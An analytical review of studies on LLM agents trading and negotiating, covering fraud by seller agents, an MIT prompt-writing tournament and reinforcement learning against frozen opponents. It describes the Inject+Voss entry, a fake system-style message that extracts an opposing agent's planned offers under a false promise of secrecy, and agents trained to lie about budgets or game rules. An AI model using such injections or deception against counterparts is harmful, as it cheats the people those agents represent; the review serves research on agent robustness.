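Lei and colleagues conclude that the agents exploit weak reputation systems without being told to, and that warranties restrain them. The sellers' prompt did not order them to cheat, but it made profit their sole objective, allowed them to advertise any quality they liked, and included the profit on a fake among its worked examples. Even so, GPT-4o was much more honest than the payoffs rewarded, with fakes making up only 13% of sales in the market without warranties.

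The buyers' behaviour was also fairly sensible. About 17% of the goods advertised as high quality were fakes, so buyers still gained about $2.60 on average from each one they bought. They earned less than they would have in an honest market, but more than if they had refused to trade.

The warranties had a large effect, but the threat of losing the deposit doesn't easily explain it. Both totals in the right-hand column are exactly what the payoffs per item give if no deposits were lost. Either the totals leave out penalties, or the remaining cheating sellers avoided them, most simply by selling fakes without a warranty. Sellers could always do this, and because buyers also bought unwarranted goods, an unwarranted fake still earned $6, so the incentive to cheat was as strong as before.

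Sellers may have expected buyers to prefer goods with a warranty and then kept their word to protect the deposit. They may also have reacted to the prompt, which now discussed honest and misleading claims at length. Most of the buyers' extra $709 came from the larger supply of genuine high-quality goods, and only about $127 from buying fewer fakes.

Lei and colleagues also posted messages in the sellers' chat about higher fees, a debt crisis or a price war. With warranties, sellers sold an average of 0 fakes after the message about fees, 1 after the one about debt and 8 after the one about a price war. Without warranties, the averages were between 7 and 10, so warranties made little difference after the price-war message. The messages themselves don't seem to have caused fraud, since sellers in the ratings-only market sold 45.8 fakes without them.

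### Asking sellers what they intend to do

Lei and colleagues interviewed every seller in each round to find out whether it was cheating deliberately. Each question described a weakness of the reputation system and offered two answers, only one of which exploited it. The sellers did not remember the interviews, so the questions couldn't affect their behavior in later rounds.

| Question, in brief | Chose to exploit the weakness |
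|---|---|
| If this were the last round, would you switch to low quality? | 100% |
| If you had many bad reviews, would you start again under a new identity? | 63.4% |
| While buyers know nothing about you, would you sell low quality? | 43.4% |
| Would you cut your prices to gain a high reputation quickly? | 23.2% |
| While ratings are delayed, would you act dishonestly? | 16.2% |

The answers are weak evidence of an intention to deceive. Selling low-quality goods is honest if the seller labels them correctly, and many honest shops cut prices to attract their first customers. Sellers in this market couldn't cut prices. In the question about a new identity, sellers read that they had committed fraud, whether or not they had. Sellers gave the fewest exploitative answers to the one question that openly mentioned dishonesty.

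The sellers' behavior only partly matched their answers. They did start again under a new identity 10.6 times per run. But every seller also said it would switch to low quality in a final round, and they all knew which round was the last. If all ten had switched, they could have made up to 90 low-quality items in that round. The market without warranties averaged 48.2 low-quality items in the first round and only 10 to 13 in each later round, including the last.

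The amount of cheating is also uncertain. Alongside the interview results, Lei and colleagues report 131.6 falsely advertised items per run, or 26% of listings, which is almost three times the number they report in the comparison with warranties. Both figures are far below the amount of cheating that the payoffs rewarded.

A test with a newer model provides more direct evidence that buyers can be careless. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used GPT-5.1 agents in markets for expert services, where the seller knows more about the customer's needs than the customer does. When the same agents met repeatedly, sellers got away with widespread fraud because customers seemed to look mostly at the price. Customers did not infer a seller's incentives from its profit margins on different services, although they could have.

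### Markets with a history

Magentic Marketplace is static. Agents don't learn from earlier sales and customers don't return to leave bad reviews, which makes comparisons easy to interpret. If researchers change one business's description and nothing else, any change in payments beyond chance must come from the description. They also know the best purchase for each customer, because they invented the goods and the customers' needs.

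A static market can't show how long a lie would keep working, because businesses in it suffer no consequences for disappointing customers. It also can't show how often real businesses would lie. The size of the losses depends on the researchers' assumptions, such as the rule that a meal without live music is worthless.

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a resale market in which agents keep their goods, ratings and past commitments. They took the goods and starting prices from a sample of eBay listings and ran three markets of 100 agents each for 30 simulated days. They then copied each market and put one of five models in charge of 20 of its agents for another week, with either ordinary instructions or instructions to cheat the other traders out of money.

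Under ordinary instructions, all five models sometimes promised the same item to several buyers. In 15.4% of the sales these agents agreed to, the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. Instructions to cheat raised that share to 33.4%, but the models differed greatly. GPT-5.4's share rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%.

Cheating raised the agents' average earnings from $20 to $33 a week, mostly through sales of things they had never owned. In 356 of the 370 bad sales under instructions to cheat, the buyer inspected the item before confirming the purchase, but an inspection in the simulator only returned the quality value stored with the listing. Wang and colleagues recalculated earnings as if inspections exposed the problem and buyers refused the item. Average earnings would then have been $17.65 a week under ordinary instructions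 and $18.18 under instructions to cheat, so almost all of the profit from cheating depended on inspections that could not reveal it.

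## A competition in writing negotiation prompts

In early 2025, a competition led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) let anyone write prompts for negotiating agents, test them in a practice area and enter them in a tournament against everyone else's. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so entrants could rehearse against the model they would face, though not against their rivals' final prompts. The dishonest sellers in the simulated marketplaces had not practised on their buyers.

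*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports that 278 people from more than 40 countries entered the competition and that their agents held 180,098 negotiations. Nearly a third of the entrants described their negotiating experience as considerable or extensive.

### From a lamp to a job contract

Entrants first practised on the sale of a used lamp. They wrote several prompts, set the resulting agents against each other and watched them haggle turn by turn. Each entrant then submitted one prompt for a different sale, of a used table, which the organisers had kept secret. The 254 agents in this first round each negotiated with every other agent twice, once as buyer and once as seller.

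The organisers then told entrants how their agents had performed against the others. They reopened the practice area with the original sale and a new landlord-tenant negotiation, and warned entrants not to fit their prompts too closely to either. After five more days of practice, 197 people submitted final prompts. Each prompt had to work in both roles and in three negotiations: the price of a used chair, a rental contract and a job contract. Entrants had already practised on a household item and a tenancy, so only the job contract was a new kind of negotiation.

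An entrant's text was only part of the model's input. The system prompt first told the model to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the advice that followed. It then gave the model's role, the details of the case and the entrant's prompt. The organisers also set a low temperature of 0.20 to make the model follow instructions closely. These choices make it easier to attribute a result to the entrant's prompt, but they may also have made the agents easier to deceive than GPT-4o-mini would be under a company's own instructions.

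A thousand practice negotiations over the chair would cost less than a dollar at the prices and message lengths that Vaccaro and colleagues list.

### How much the prompt mattered

In the chair sale, a store would sell the buyer a similar chair for $120 or buy the seller's chair for $40, so the bargaining range was $80 wide. Counting failed negotiations as zero, the average agent gained $27.64 per attempt (35% of the range). The best agent gained $49.13 (61%) and the worst $9.80 (12%).

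Luck explains little of this spread. If all 197 prompts had been equally good, the standard deviation of the agents' averages over 392 sales each would have been about $1.55, but it was actually $4.59. Replacing GPT-4.1 with o3 in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament raised the same measure, averaged over both roles, from 43% to 60%. That tournament used different goods and opponents, and choosing the best of 197 entries favors prompting in this comparison. Still, a good prompt seems to help a weak model about as much as switching to a better one.

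Part of the spread came from agents that were bad at the task. About a third of the chair sales failed, although any price between $40 and $120 would have helped both sides. Some agents also agreed to prices beyond their own limits. In the table sale, each side gained an average of about $50 per completed deal, so the bargaining range was about $100 wide. If every price had fallen inside that range, all the gains would have been between $0 and $100, with a standard deviation of at most $50. The standard deviation was $63, so one side must have lost money in some of these sales, unless the software misread the prices.

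### Warmth and dominance

Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pressing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers separately scored a fifth of the prompts, and those scores agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

The next table shows their statistical model's estimate of how much an agent's result changes when its prompt's score rises from 0 to 100 on each scale. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

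| Negotiation (average result) | Warmth, all attempts | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all attempts | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table ($37) | +$12 | −$12 | −$2* | +$1* |
| Chair ($28) | +$6 | −$2* | +$6 | +$8 |
| Job contract (1,634 points) | +223 | −66 | +52* | +56 |
| Rental contract (1,900 points) | +452 | −179 | −33* | +20* |

Warm agents did better over all attempts because they closed more deals. In the chair sale, at a middling level of dominance, the model's predicted deal rate is roughly 56% for a prompt with no warmth and 78% for one with maximum warmth. Warm agents usually got slightly worse terms on the deals they closed.

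The scoring made it worthwhile to give up some points for a better chance of a deal. An agent that failed to agree on a contract received 500 points, while agents that agreed averaged about 2,140 for the job and 2,720 for the tenancy. Failing to agree therefore lost an agent far more than the 66 or 179 points that a very warm agent gave up in a deal. Warmth would be less worthwhile for an owner with a good alternative to the deal. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, an MIT negotiation researcher and one of the study's authors, says that warmth may also matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay at the table even if the other is cold.

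The evidence on dominance is weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that dominant agents get better terms but cause more negotiations to fail. The effect on terms is clear in the chair sale, weak in the job contract and absent in the other two cases. Dominance has no significant relationship with the deal rate in any of the four. They infer the effect on failures indirectly, from the findings that dominant agents had longer conversations and that longer conversations failed more often. Aggressive instructions also had only weak effects when Anthropic's employees let agents trade their belongings.

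The competition did not assign warmth at random, so warm prompts may have been better in other ways. For example, one entry, called Loser, told its agent to be the worst negotiator possible. It scored 0 for both warmth and dominance, so its failures count as evidence against coldness in the analysis. Based on the published figures, warmth and dominance together account for only about a tenth of the variation in agents' average gains in the chair sale.

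Vaccaro and colleagues compare their result with the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the 1980s, in which "nice" programs did best at the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game about cooperation. The comparison is fairly loose, because Axelrod's programs met the same opponent many times and could reward kindness or punish betrayal, while the MIT agents carried no memory from one negotiation to the next. Warmth therefore had to work within a single conversation, by keeping the other agent talking until they agreed.

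### Four chair sellers

Vaccaro and colleagues print sample chair sales by agents with extreme scores.

| Seller | Warmth | Dominance | First asking price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Nice Guy | 95 | 20 | $100 | Sold for $80 |
| Therapist 2.0 | 95 | 85 | $150 | Sold for $126, with a cushion |
| The Art of the Deal | 0 | 100 | $150 | No deal |
| Loser | 0 | 0 | $200 | No deal |

The Art of the Deal, a seller, had instructions to lie, threaten and never show weakness. It opened at $150, and its buyer offered $125 for a chair that the store sold for $120. The seller rejected the offer, insulted the buyer and made no sale. Therapist 2.0 also opened at $150, but it praised the buyer's commitment to a budget and asked about the buyer's plans for the chair. Its prompt combined sympathy with orders to open at an extreme price and to use anything the buyer let slip. Its buyer paid $126,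 which was $6 more than the store's price.

These examples are hand-picked, but they show a weakness that the warmth scores don't measure. In all six chair sales that Vaccaro and colleagues print, the buyer mentioned the store's $120 price in its first message. The buyers meant this as an argument for a low price, but it also told the seller the most they should be willing to pay. Two of the six sellers volunteered their $40 fallback. Zhu, Sun and colleagues had seen buyers reveal their budgets when sellers asked, but these agents disclosed their limits unprompted.

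Mr. Nice Guy did not use the information. Just after its buyer mentioned the $120 chair, Mr. Nice Guy cut its price from $100 to $90, and it later accepted $80.

### Inject+Voss

The best-known entry was designed to collect such information. Taivo Pungas, an executive at Pactum, which sells AI negotiation software, called it Inject+Voss. It combined a prompt injection with a tactic from the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

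Inject+Voss first asked for an offer. It then sent a message formatted like a routine system request, asking the other agent to list the offers it planned to make, including its final one, and falsely promising that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. If the other agent complied, Inject+Voss accepted the last offer on the list. If not, it answered every offer with Voss's question, "How am I supposed to do that?", until the offers stopped improving.

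In the sample sale, the buyer listed $100, $110 and $120, and Inject+Voss took the $120, capturing the whole surplus. The buyer had already mentioned the store's price, so the injection revealed little new information, but it got the buyer to commit to paying that price without haggling.

This trick combines injection with lying. The request to fill in a list works because the model treats it as an instruction, while the promise of secrecy is a false statement that a person might also believe. As Walsh points out, people would probably recognise the request as inappropriate. Even a human buyer who believed the promise would have little reason to fill in the list.

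Accounts differ on how well the trick worked. In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, Pungas reports winning first place for value claimed. An early draft by Vaccaro and colleagues, based on about 120,000 negotiations and 253 entrants, also ranked Inject+Voss first, but put it in the bottom 4% for how satisfied its counterparts were. Their later version, based on all 180,098 negotiations, ranks it second for value claimed and in the bottom 12% for satisfaction.

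The low satisfaction probably arose because many of the exploiting agent's negotiations failed. The draft instead attributes it to other agents finding exploitation unpleasant. The opposing agent rated its satisfaction in a survey designed for people, and its answers depended almost entirely on whether there was a deal. In the chair sale, the ratings averaged about 5.7 after a deal, with a standard deviation of only 0.15, and, by implication, about 3.4 after a failure. An agent that had given away its entire surplus probably rated the sale almost as highly as one that had paid half as much. Takenami and colleagues had also found that GPT-4o buyers were satisfied with bad prices.

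Inject+Voss ranked second, so if it often failed to reach a deal, it must have taken far more than half of the surplus in the deals it closed. Its rule of holding out until the other side had repeated the same offer five times would explain both the failures and the large share of the surplus.

### NegoMate

NegoMate won overall, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which announced the study's publication in *PNAS*. Its prompt required the agent to prepare before bargaining by writing out its role, ranking its objectives, working through eight more headings and then summarising its opening stance, concession plan and bottom line. The agent also had to avoid naming the first price.

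The prompt told NegoMate to put this analysis between special markers, and the early draft describes safeguards to stop the other agent from reading it. In the sample sale, a buyer who read the analysis would have learned that the seller's fallback was $40 and that NegoMate had decided not to go below $100. NegoMate sold the chair for $100, which gave it 75% of the surplus.

In the paper's early draft, NegoMate reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and was in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for counterpart satisfaction. In the paper's later version, it ranks first for points earned in the contract negotiations, second for satisfaction and third for value created (the two sides' combined points).

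These rankings largely measure how often an agent reached a deal. The combined value of a completed job contract to the two sides was almost constant, at about 4,300 points with a standard deviation of 87, so an agent created more value mainly by failing less often. Satisfaction also depended on reaching a deal, as with Inject+Voss. NegoMate's main accomplishment was to close many deals without giving up much in them, which was hard because very warm agents tended to get worse terms.

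The two agents benefited from different features of GPT-4o-mini, and their advantages might not carry over to other models. NegoMate made the model reason at length, which it doesn't do unless told to. Reasoning models do this anyway, so the prompt might help them little. Inject+Voss relied on the model's tendency to follow instructions from the other negotiator. Injections in sellers' descriptions redirected many purchases by GPT-4o but almost none by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the success of Inject+Voss might also vary by model.

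### New scenarios on the same model

A negotiator that rehearses has to guess its future opponent's private instructions. The competition tested how much this matters. Entrants practised against agents whose prompts they had written themselves, and their final prompts then competed against 196 others that the entrants had never seen. Some prompts did consistently well, and the rankings stabilised after about 200 negotiations per agent. So a prompt can work against many different sets of instructions on one model, at least where the case resembles those it was written for.

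It is much harder to say how much the practice contributed. The tournament had no untuned baseline agent, such as GPT-4o-mini with a blank prompt. Comparing the first round with the final doesn't help, because the goods and the opponents both changed. The average share of the surplus can't show improvement either, because one side's gain in a sale is the other's loss. If every entrant had become twice as skilled, the average agent would still have taken half of the surplus in the deals it closed.

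Vaccaro and colleagues followed 157 people who entered both rounds. After practice and feedback, their prompts became less warm and more dominant. The entrants may have been adapting to rivals who bargained hard, or copying what seemed to win. Based on the study's other results, less warmth should have led to fewer deals. The deal rate was indeed lower in the chair sale (68%) than in the table sale (75%), though the difference between the two cases could account for that. Practice does not necessarily improve a prompt, especially if an entrant looks at the prices of completed sales and ignores the sales that failed.

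The larger gap is that every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the competition did not test whether the prompts work against other models. The wording of Inject+Voss is only weak evidence about whether it exploits a weakness that other models share. The injection mentions no model, product or price, so anyone could try it on any agent without preparation. But Pungas could test it against GPT-4o-mini in the practice area, and a negotiator without that chance would risk ending the talks by using it.

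### Other contests of 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a rerun of the competition's prompts on another model, and other recent contests don't fill the gap. The longest-running, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), began in 2010 and was never limited to language models. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026) describes two leagues for which entrants designed agents. In one, the agents negotiated a series of linked deals with several opponents, and in the other they tried to make a profit in a supply chain. Each agent met all the others in randomised scenarios, which discourages tuning to one case. In a pilot contest with a €1,000 prize pool, conference participants also negotiated against agents, and ANAC lists a human-agent league among its contests for 2026 and 2027. People who return to such a league could learn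 an agent's habits, and so practise without a copy of the model.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on negotiation cases adapted from courses at an elite business school. The agents negotiate with copies of themselves, with other agents and with trained business students, and a representative frontier agent did at least as well as the students. The paper also assesses how well each agent follows instructions, whether it calculates correctly and how much it deceives. Such rankings help an owner choose an agent, but they don't show what a prompt tuned on one model would earn against another model.

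In the freight-market tournament by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, nine language models took turns competing against the same three conventional rivals, which makes the models easier to compare. A transfer test could similarly keep the tuned agent fixed and change the model it faces.

The closest study to a rerun is *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"*, which repeats a different set of negotiation games involving several parties. It uses GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It also measures how much information the models leak and checks whether agents can reach agreement without communicating. The study tests whether findings about negotiation hold across models, but not whether a tuned agent keeps its advantage.

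Vaccaro and colleagues have promised to release the prompts and suggest running them on other systems. At the prices and message lengths they list for GPT-4o, repeating all 38,612 chair sales would cost about $500. A cheaper version could have Inject+Voss, NegoMate and an agent with a blank prompt each negotiate with a few unfamiliar models. The blank prompt would provide the untuned baseline that the tournament lacked.

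## Agents trained against a fixed model

Entrants in the MIT competition could practise against GPT-4o-mini, but they could change only the wording of a prompt. Reinforcement learning instead changes the agent's weights over thousands of practice negotiations. Unlike the competition, the most useful study of this method for haggling, by Liu and colleagues, compares the trained agent with an untrained copy and tests it against a seller it had not faced in training.

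### How training against a frozen model works

The opponent is frozen, meaning its weights don't change during training. The agent is usually an open model, because the trainer must be able to change its weights. The opponent can be a closed model that the trainer can access only through a paid API.

In each training cycle, a program picks a product and has the agent negotiate for it several times. The attempts turn out differently because both models choose their words partly at random. The program scores each attempt with a formula, then adjusts the agent's weights to make the moves in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

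Suppose a buyer with a $100 limit tries four times to buy the bicycle that cost the seller $60. It pays $100, $90 and $70 in the first three attempts and fails to make a deal in the fourth. If each attempt is scored by the buyer's share of the $40 surplus, the scores are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The training program makes the moves in the $70 attempt more likely because it scored above average, doesn't change the likelihood of those in the $90 attempt, and makes the rest less likely. This method is called group relative policy optimisation, and it doesn't require examples of good haggling. Most of the studies below use some version of it.

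Because the opponent never changes, the agent can earn more by exploiting any of its habits, whether or not other models share them.

### A buyer trained against its own model

Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, as both buyer and seller, but trained only the buyer. They used 802 Amazon products for training and kept another 128 for testing. Each training round had eight attempts at each of 64 products, so the 60 rounds came to about 31,000 negotiations. The buyer could send at most six messages per negotiation.

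The reward was the score described in the background section. The buyer received its share of the surplus for a purchase within its budget, 0 if the talks failed and a negative number for overspending. If the buyer offered more than its budget or broke the required format, the negotiation ended at once with the full penalty of −1.

Before training, the buyer made opening offers close to its budget. Over the first 12 rounds it learned to open much lower, and its share of the surplus rose. Between rounds 12 and 20 it opened so low that sellers often refused to sell, and its reward stopped rising. It then raised its opening offers slightly and closed more deals. From round 30 its opening offers fell again, but this time the deal rate held at about 90%.

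Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion. Their main example is a bottle of cologne listed at $70. It cost the seller $23.24, and the buyer's budget was $56. The untrained buyer offered $50, then announced that $56 was its maximum and paid it. The trained buyer offered $10, $25 and finally $30, claiming it could go no higher. The seller accepted, which gave the buyer 79% of the surplus.

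The buyer's claim was false, since it had another $26 to spend, and its reward didn't depend on honesty. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also found that training agents with a reward for profit alone made them less honest. But it's unclear how much the claim influenced the seller. The seller had just asked for $35, and $30 is exactly halfway between that and the buyer's previous offer of $25, so a seller that tends to split the difference would have accepted it anyway. Better-timed offers could explain the fourth phase as well as persuasion does. Testing the trained buyer with its messages removed would help separate the two explanations.

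### How much of the advantage carried over

Liu and colleagues tested the trained buyer on the 128 new products, first with the Qwen seller and then with GPT-5.4, a seller it had not trained against. The table gives average rewards, with deal rates in brackets. GPT-5.4 used its high reasoning setting as both buyer and seller.

| Buyer | Qwen3-30B sells (known) | GPT-5.4 sells (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
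| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.766 (92%) | 0.408 (75%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 (92%) | 0.182 (91%) |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.013 (73%) | −0.274 (61%) |

The transfer measure from the background section compares the trained buyer with its untrained self. Training raised the buyer's result from 0.013 to 0.766 against the known seller, a gain of 0.753, and from −0.274 to 0.408 against the unseen one, a gain of 0.682, so about 90% of the gain carried over.

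An owner might care more about the comparison with GPT-5.4, the best untrained buyer. The trained buyer led it by 0.364 against the known seller and 0.226 against the unseen one, so only 62% of this advantage carried over. Training still earned more than switching to a better model, even against the unseen seller.

The two figures differ mainly because the untrained buyer exceeded its budget more often with the GPT-5.4 seller (32% of negotiations) than with the Qwen seller (10%), losing a full point each time. The trained buyer almost never exceeded its budget, so much of its gain against GPT-5.4 came from staying within it rather than from bargaining better.

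With overspending scored as zero, like any other failure, the untrained buyer captured about 18% of the surplus per attempt from the Qwen seller and 4% from the GPT-5.4 seller. The trained buyer captured 77% and 41%. It gained about 60 points against Qwen and 37 against GPT-5.4, so 62% of the gain carried over to the GPT-5.4 seller, the same share as with the GPT-5.4 baseline.

GPT-5.4 was a harder seller for every buyer, so the 62% figure doesn't show that the other 38% was specific to Qwen. Kimi K2 Thinking, a much larger open model that had trained against neither seller, fell from 0.342 against Qwen to 0.106 against GPT-5.4. As the background section noted, a tougher seller can by itself shrink a gap measured in points. The trained buyer's lead over the GPT-5.4 buyer grew slightly as a ratio, from 1.9 to 2.2, but shrank as an odds ratio, from about 4.9 to 3.1. These figures don't show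 how large the part specific to Qwen was.

The deal rates are a better hint that there was one. The GPT-5.4 buyer's deal rate was about the same with either seller, but the trained buyer's fell from 92% with the Qwen seller to 75% with the GPT-5.4 seller. The trained buyer had apparently learned how hard it could push a Qwen seller, and GPT-5.4 did not always accept its terms. Still, any buyer this demanding might close fewer deals with a firmer seller.

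Other parts of the test make transfer look easier than it might be in practice. Both sellers had the same prompt and time limit, and sold products from the same dataset. The buyer may have learned how far below list price sellers' costs usually are in that dataset, which would help against any seller there but less in a different market. Changes like this can remove the benefit of training entirely. In the freight-market tournament, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues trained one program alongside its future rivals, but it did badly because its input values in the tournament didn't match those from its training.

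Liu and colleagues banned sales below cost so that the buyer would learn to bargain rather than exploit the seller's mistakes. The results therefore leave out what may be the worst damage a rehearsed buyer could do. The ban may also have raised the transfer figures, since a trick that relies on one model's arithmetic mistakes is less likely to work on another model.

All these figures come from one trained buyer and one unseen seller. Sampling error alone could move the 62% by about 15 points in either direction.

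### Begging, insulting and unyielding sellers

Liu and colleagues also tested the buyer against new seller behaviours. They kept Qwen3-30B as the seller but prompted it to plead desperately for a better price, to insult and threaten the buyer, or to refuse almost every offer. Deal rates are again in brackets.

| Seller | Trained Qwen3-30B buys | GPT-5.4 buys | Untrained Qwen3-30B buys |
|---|---|---|---|
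| Ordinary | 0.766 (92%) | 0.402 (92%) | 0.013 (73%) |
| Begging | 0.695 (77%) | 0.380 (89%) | −0.017 (59%) |
| Insulting | 0.499 (73%) | 0.227 (64%) | −0.158 (35%) |
| Unyielding | 0.117 (40%) | 0.026 (7%) | −0.369 (1%) |

Liu and colleagues report two sets of scores for GPT-5.4 against the last two sellers. The table uses the set they report with deal rates. The other scores are lower, at 0.126 and −0.001.

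They suggest that general-purpose models did badly against the begging seller because of "artificial empathy". But GPT-5.4 earned almost as much from the begging seller as from the ordinary one, so pleading can't explain why GPT-5.4 earned so much less than the trained buyer. Pleading didn't get sellers a better price from the trained buyer either. Fewer sales closed, but the buyer's share of those that did rose from 84% to about 91%.

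The seller that refused to yield protected its prices far better than the one that begged, but it lost most of its sales. The trained buyer still closed 40% of its negotiations with the unyielding seller, while GPT-5.4 closed 7%. Liu and colleagues describe the trained buyer's share of the surplus as more than eight times that of the best other model. That multiple means little because the other model's share was close to zero, and the multiple falls to about four with the second set of scores.

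In these tests, the buyer outscored GPT-5.4 under all three new prompts, although it had trained only against the ordinary one. Rehearsing against a model therefore seems to help even when the model's private instructions change. The tests don't show how the buyer would do against a different model with hostile instructions.

### Imitation that worked and practice that didn't

Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and got almost the opposite result. They first trained the models to imitate the turns of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, in negotiations with itself. They then used reinforcement learning to train the Qwen models, sometimes as the buyer and sometimes as the seller, against a frozen GPT-4.1. After each stage, they tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which was not used in training.

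Imitation raised the 8B buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals from 22.4% to 40.8% against GPT-4.1, and from 11.2% to 36.1% against o3-mini. Reinforcement learning then reduced the shares to 20.4% and 11.6%, close to their original levels. The next table shows surplus share multiplied by deal rate for every agent, using only products with a bargaining range.

| Agent | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
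|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 16% | 35% | 14% |
| 8B buyer | o3-mini | 7% | 29% | 8% |
| 8B seller | GPT-4.1 | 26% | 43% | 25% |
| 8B seller | o3-mini | 17% | 37% | 18% |
| 14B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 23% | 32% | 21% |
| 14B buyer | o3-mini | 12% | 24% | 12% |
| 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 38% | 29% | 40% |
| 14B seller | o3-mini | 31% | 25% | 36% |

Imitation helped in six of the eight cases. It did not help the 14B seller, which became so selective that its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 49%.

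The agents had not yet practised against either opponent, so none of the gain from imitation came from rehearsal against the target. They had learned a way of bargaining that worked on both opponents and across price levels. Among the fifth of products with the lowest buyer limits, the 8B buyer took 1.8% of the surplus from o3-mini before imitation and 31.5% afterward. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that it had learned to scale its offers to the goods' value instead of memorising prices.

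They blame the failure of the second stage on the reward:

reward = 0.5 × (valid format) + 0.5 × (commands that ran) + 0.5 × (consistent offers) + surplus share.

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The surplus term was 0 both when the agent walked away and when it accepted a deal beyond its own limit. If a seller's cost is $60 and the buyer will pay only $50, selling at $50 scored the same as refusing. Since accepting a deal could raise the score but never lower it, the reward favoured closing deals.

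This explains well why the agents broke their limits. When no profitable deal existed, the 8B seller sold at a loss to GPT-4.1 in 4% of cases before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, the rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5%, higher than before any training. Liu and colleagues subtracted a full point when their buyer exceeded its budget, and it almost stopped doing so within a few rounds.

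It explains the lost surplus less well. A bigger share still earned a bigger reward, yet training reduced the 8B buyer's share of the surplus per attempt against GPT-4.1 from 35% to 14%. Liu and colleagues also gave failed negotiations a score of zero, but their buyer became tougher.

The other three reward terms may be part of the reason, since together they were worth up to 1.5 points, while surplus was worth at most 1. A short negotiation with quick concessions gives an agent few chances to make a formatting error or an inconsistent offer. Negotiations too long for the training software received no reward, although this happened in only about 3% of cases at the start. An agent could therefore have raised its total reward while giving up surplus. Tracking the four terms separately during training would show whether this happened.

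*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) uses a different reward to train seller models of several sizes against a frozen buyer, over contracts with seven to ten terms. The seller earns its own gain from the contract, minus small penalties for malformed or slow negotiations, but loses a fixed amount if there is no deal. That loss gives it even more reason to close, and the larger the loss, the more surplus it is worth conceding to reach a deal.

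Practising against GPT-4.1 did not teach the agents to push it into loss-making deals, either. After every stage of training, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini made such deals with them in fewer than 1% of cases. In the tournament, o3 had pushed GPT-4.1 into loss-making deals far more often without any practice.

### A small model that learned to mislead larger ones

Agents can also learn through practice to tell a lie that works. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained agents on Trust-and-Split, a game in which two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then each request a number of coins. If the requests add up to more than ten, each player gets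 a share proportional to their request. Both players see each other's hands and requests before the next round.

Two honest players do best by giving all ten coins to whoever has the winning hand, which earns each an average of 50 points per round. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 17 times as many parameters. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, and the gap in their earnings kept growing. One of its methods was to misstate the rules. For example, when it held scissors and GPT-OSS held rock, it wrote that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS should therefore ask for fewer coins. GPT-OSS accepted this, and in the published example its reasoning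 dealt with arithmetic and never addressed whether the claim was true.

The same training also worked against GPT-5 nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, although Piche and colleagues ran it only once. That run took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and $300 in fees.

Neither trained agent was tested against a model it had not practised on, so how well it would do against one is unknown. But the printed conversations show the false claim about the hands working on both GPT-OSS and GPT-5 nano, after separate training runs. This suggests that training found a weakness the two models share, which a player who thought of the lie could exploit without practice. Both targets used their low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might be enough for them to notice the mistake.

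### Training an agent to retaliate

Piche and colleagues also looked for a defence. When they trained copies of a model together with ordinary reinforcement learning, the copies became greedy. Greedy agents are hard to exploit, but they earn little from each other. A method called Advantage Alignment aims for agents that cooperate with cooperative players and punish greedy ones. It changes the credit that training gives to a move in round *t* to

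own(*t*) + β × other(*t*) × past(*t*).

Here own(*t*) is how much better the agent did from that round onward than in comparable games, and other(*t*) is the same figure for its opponent. The last factor, past(*t*), adds up the agent's own figures from earlier rounds, giving recent ones more weight. The constant β sets the strength of the effect. Training favours moves that help the opponent if past(*t*) is positive, meaning earlier rounds went well for the agent, and moves that hurt the opponent if it is negative.

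In Trust-and-Split, agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 26.2 points per round against greedy agents, which earned 30.0. Agents trained to be purely cooperative earned 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6. When Advantage Alignment agents played copies of themselves, they averaged 41.6 points, compared with 27.5 when two greedy agents played each other.

Piche and colleagues then froze these agents and trained new ones to earn as much as possible from them. Across eight runs, the new agents gained no advantage and learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned them the most. The same kind of training had beaten GPT-OSS, though its failure here doesn't prove that no attack exists.

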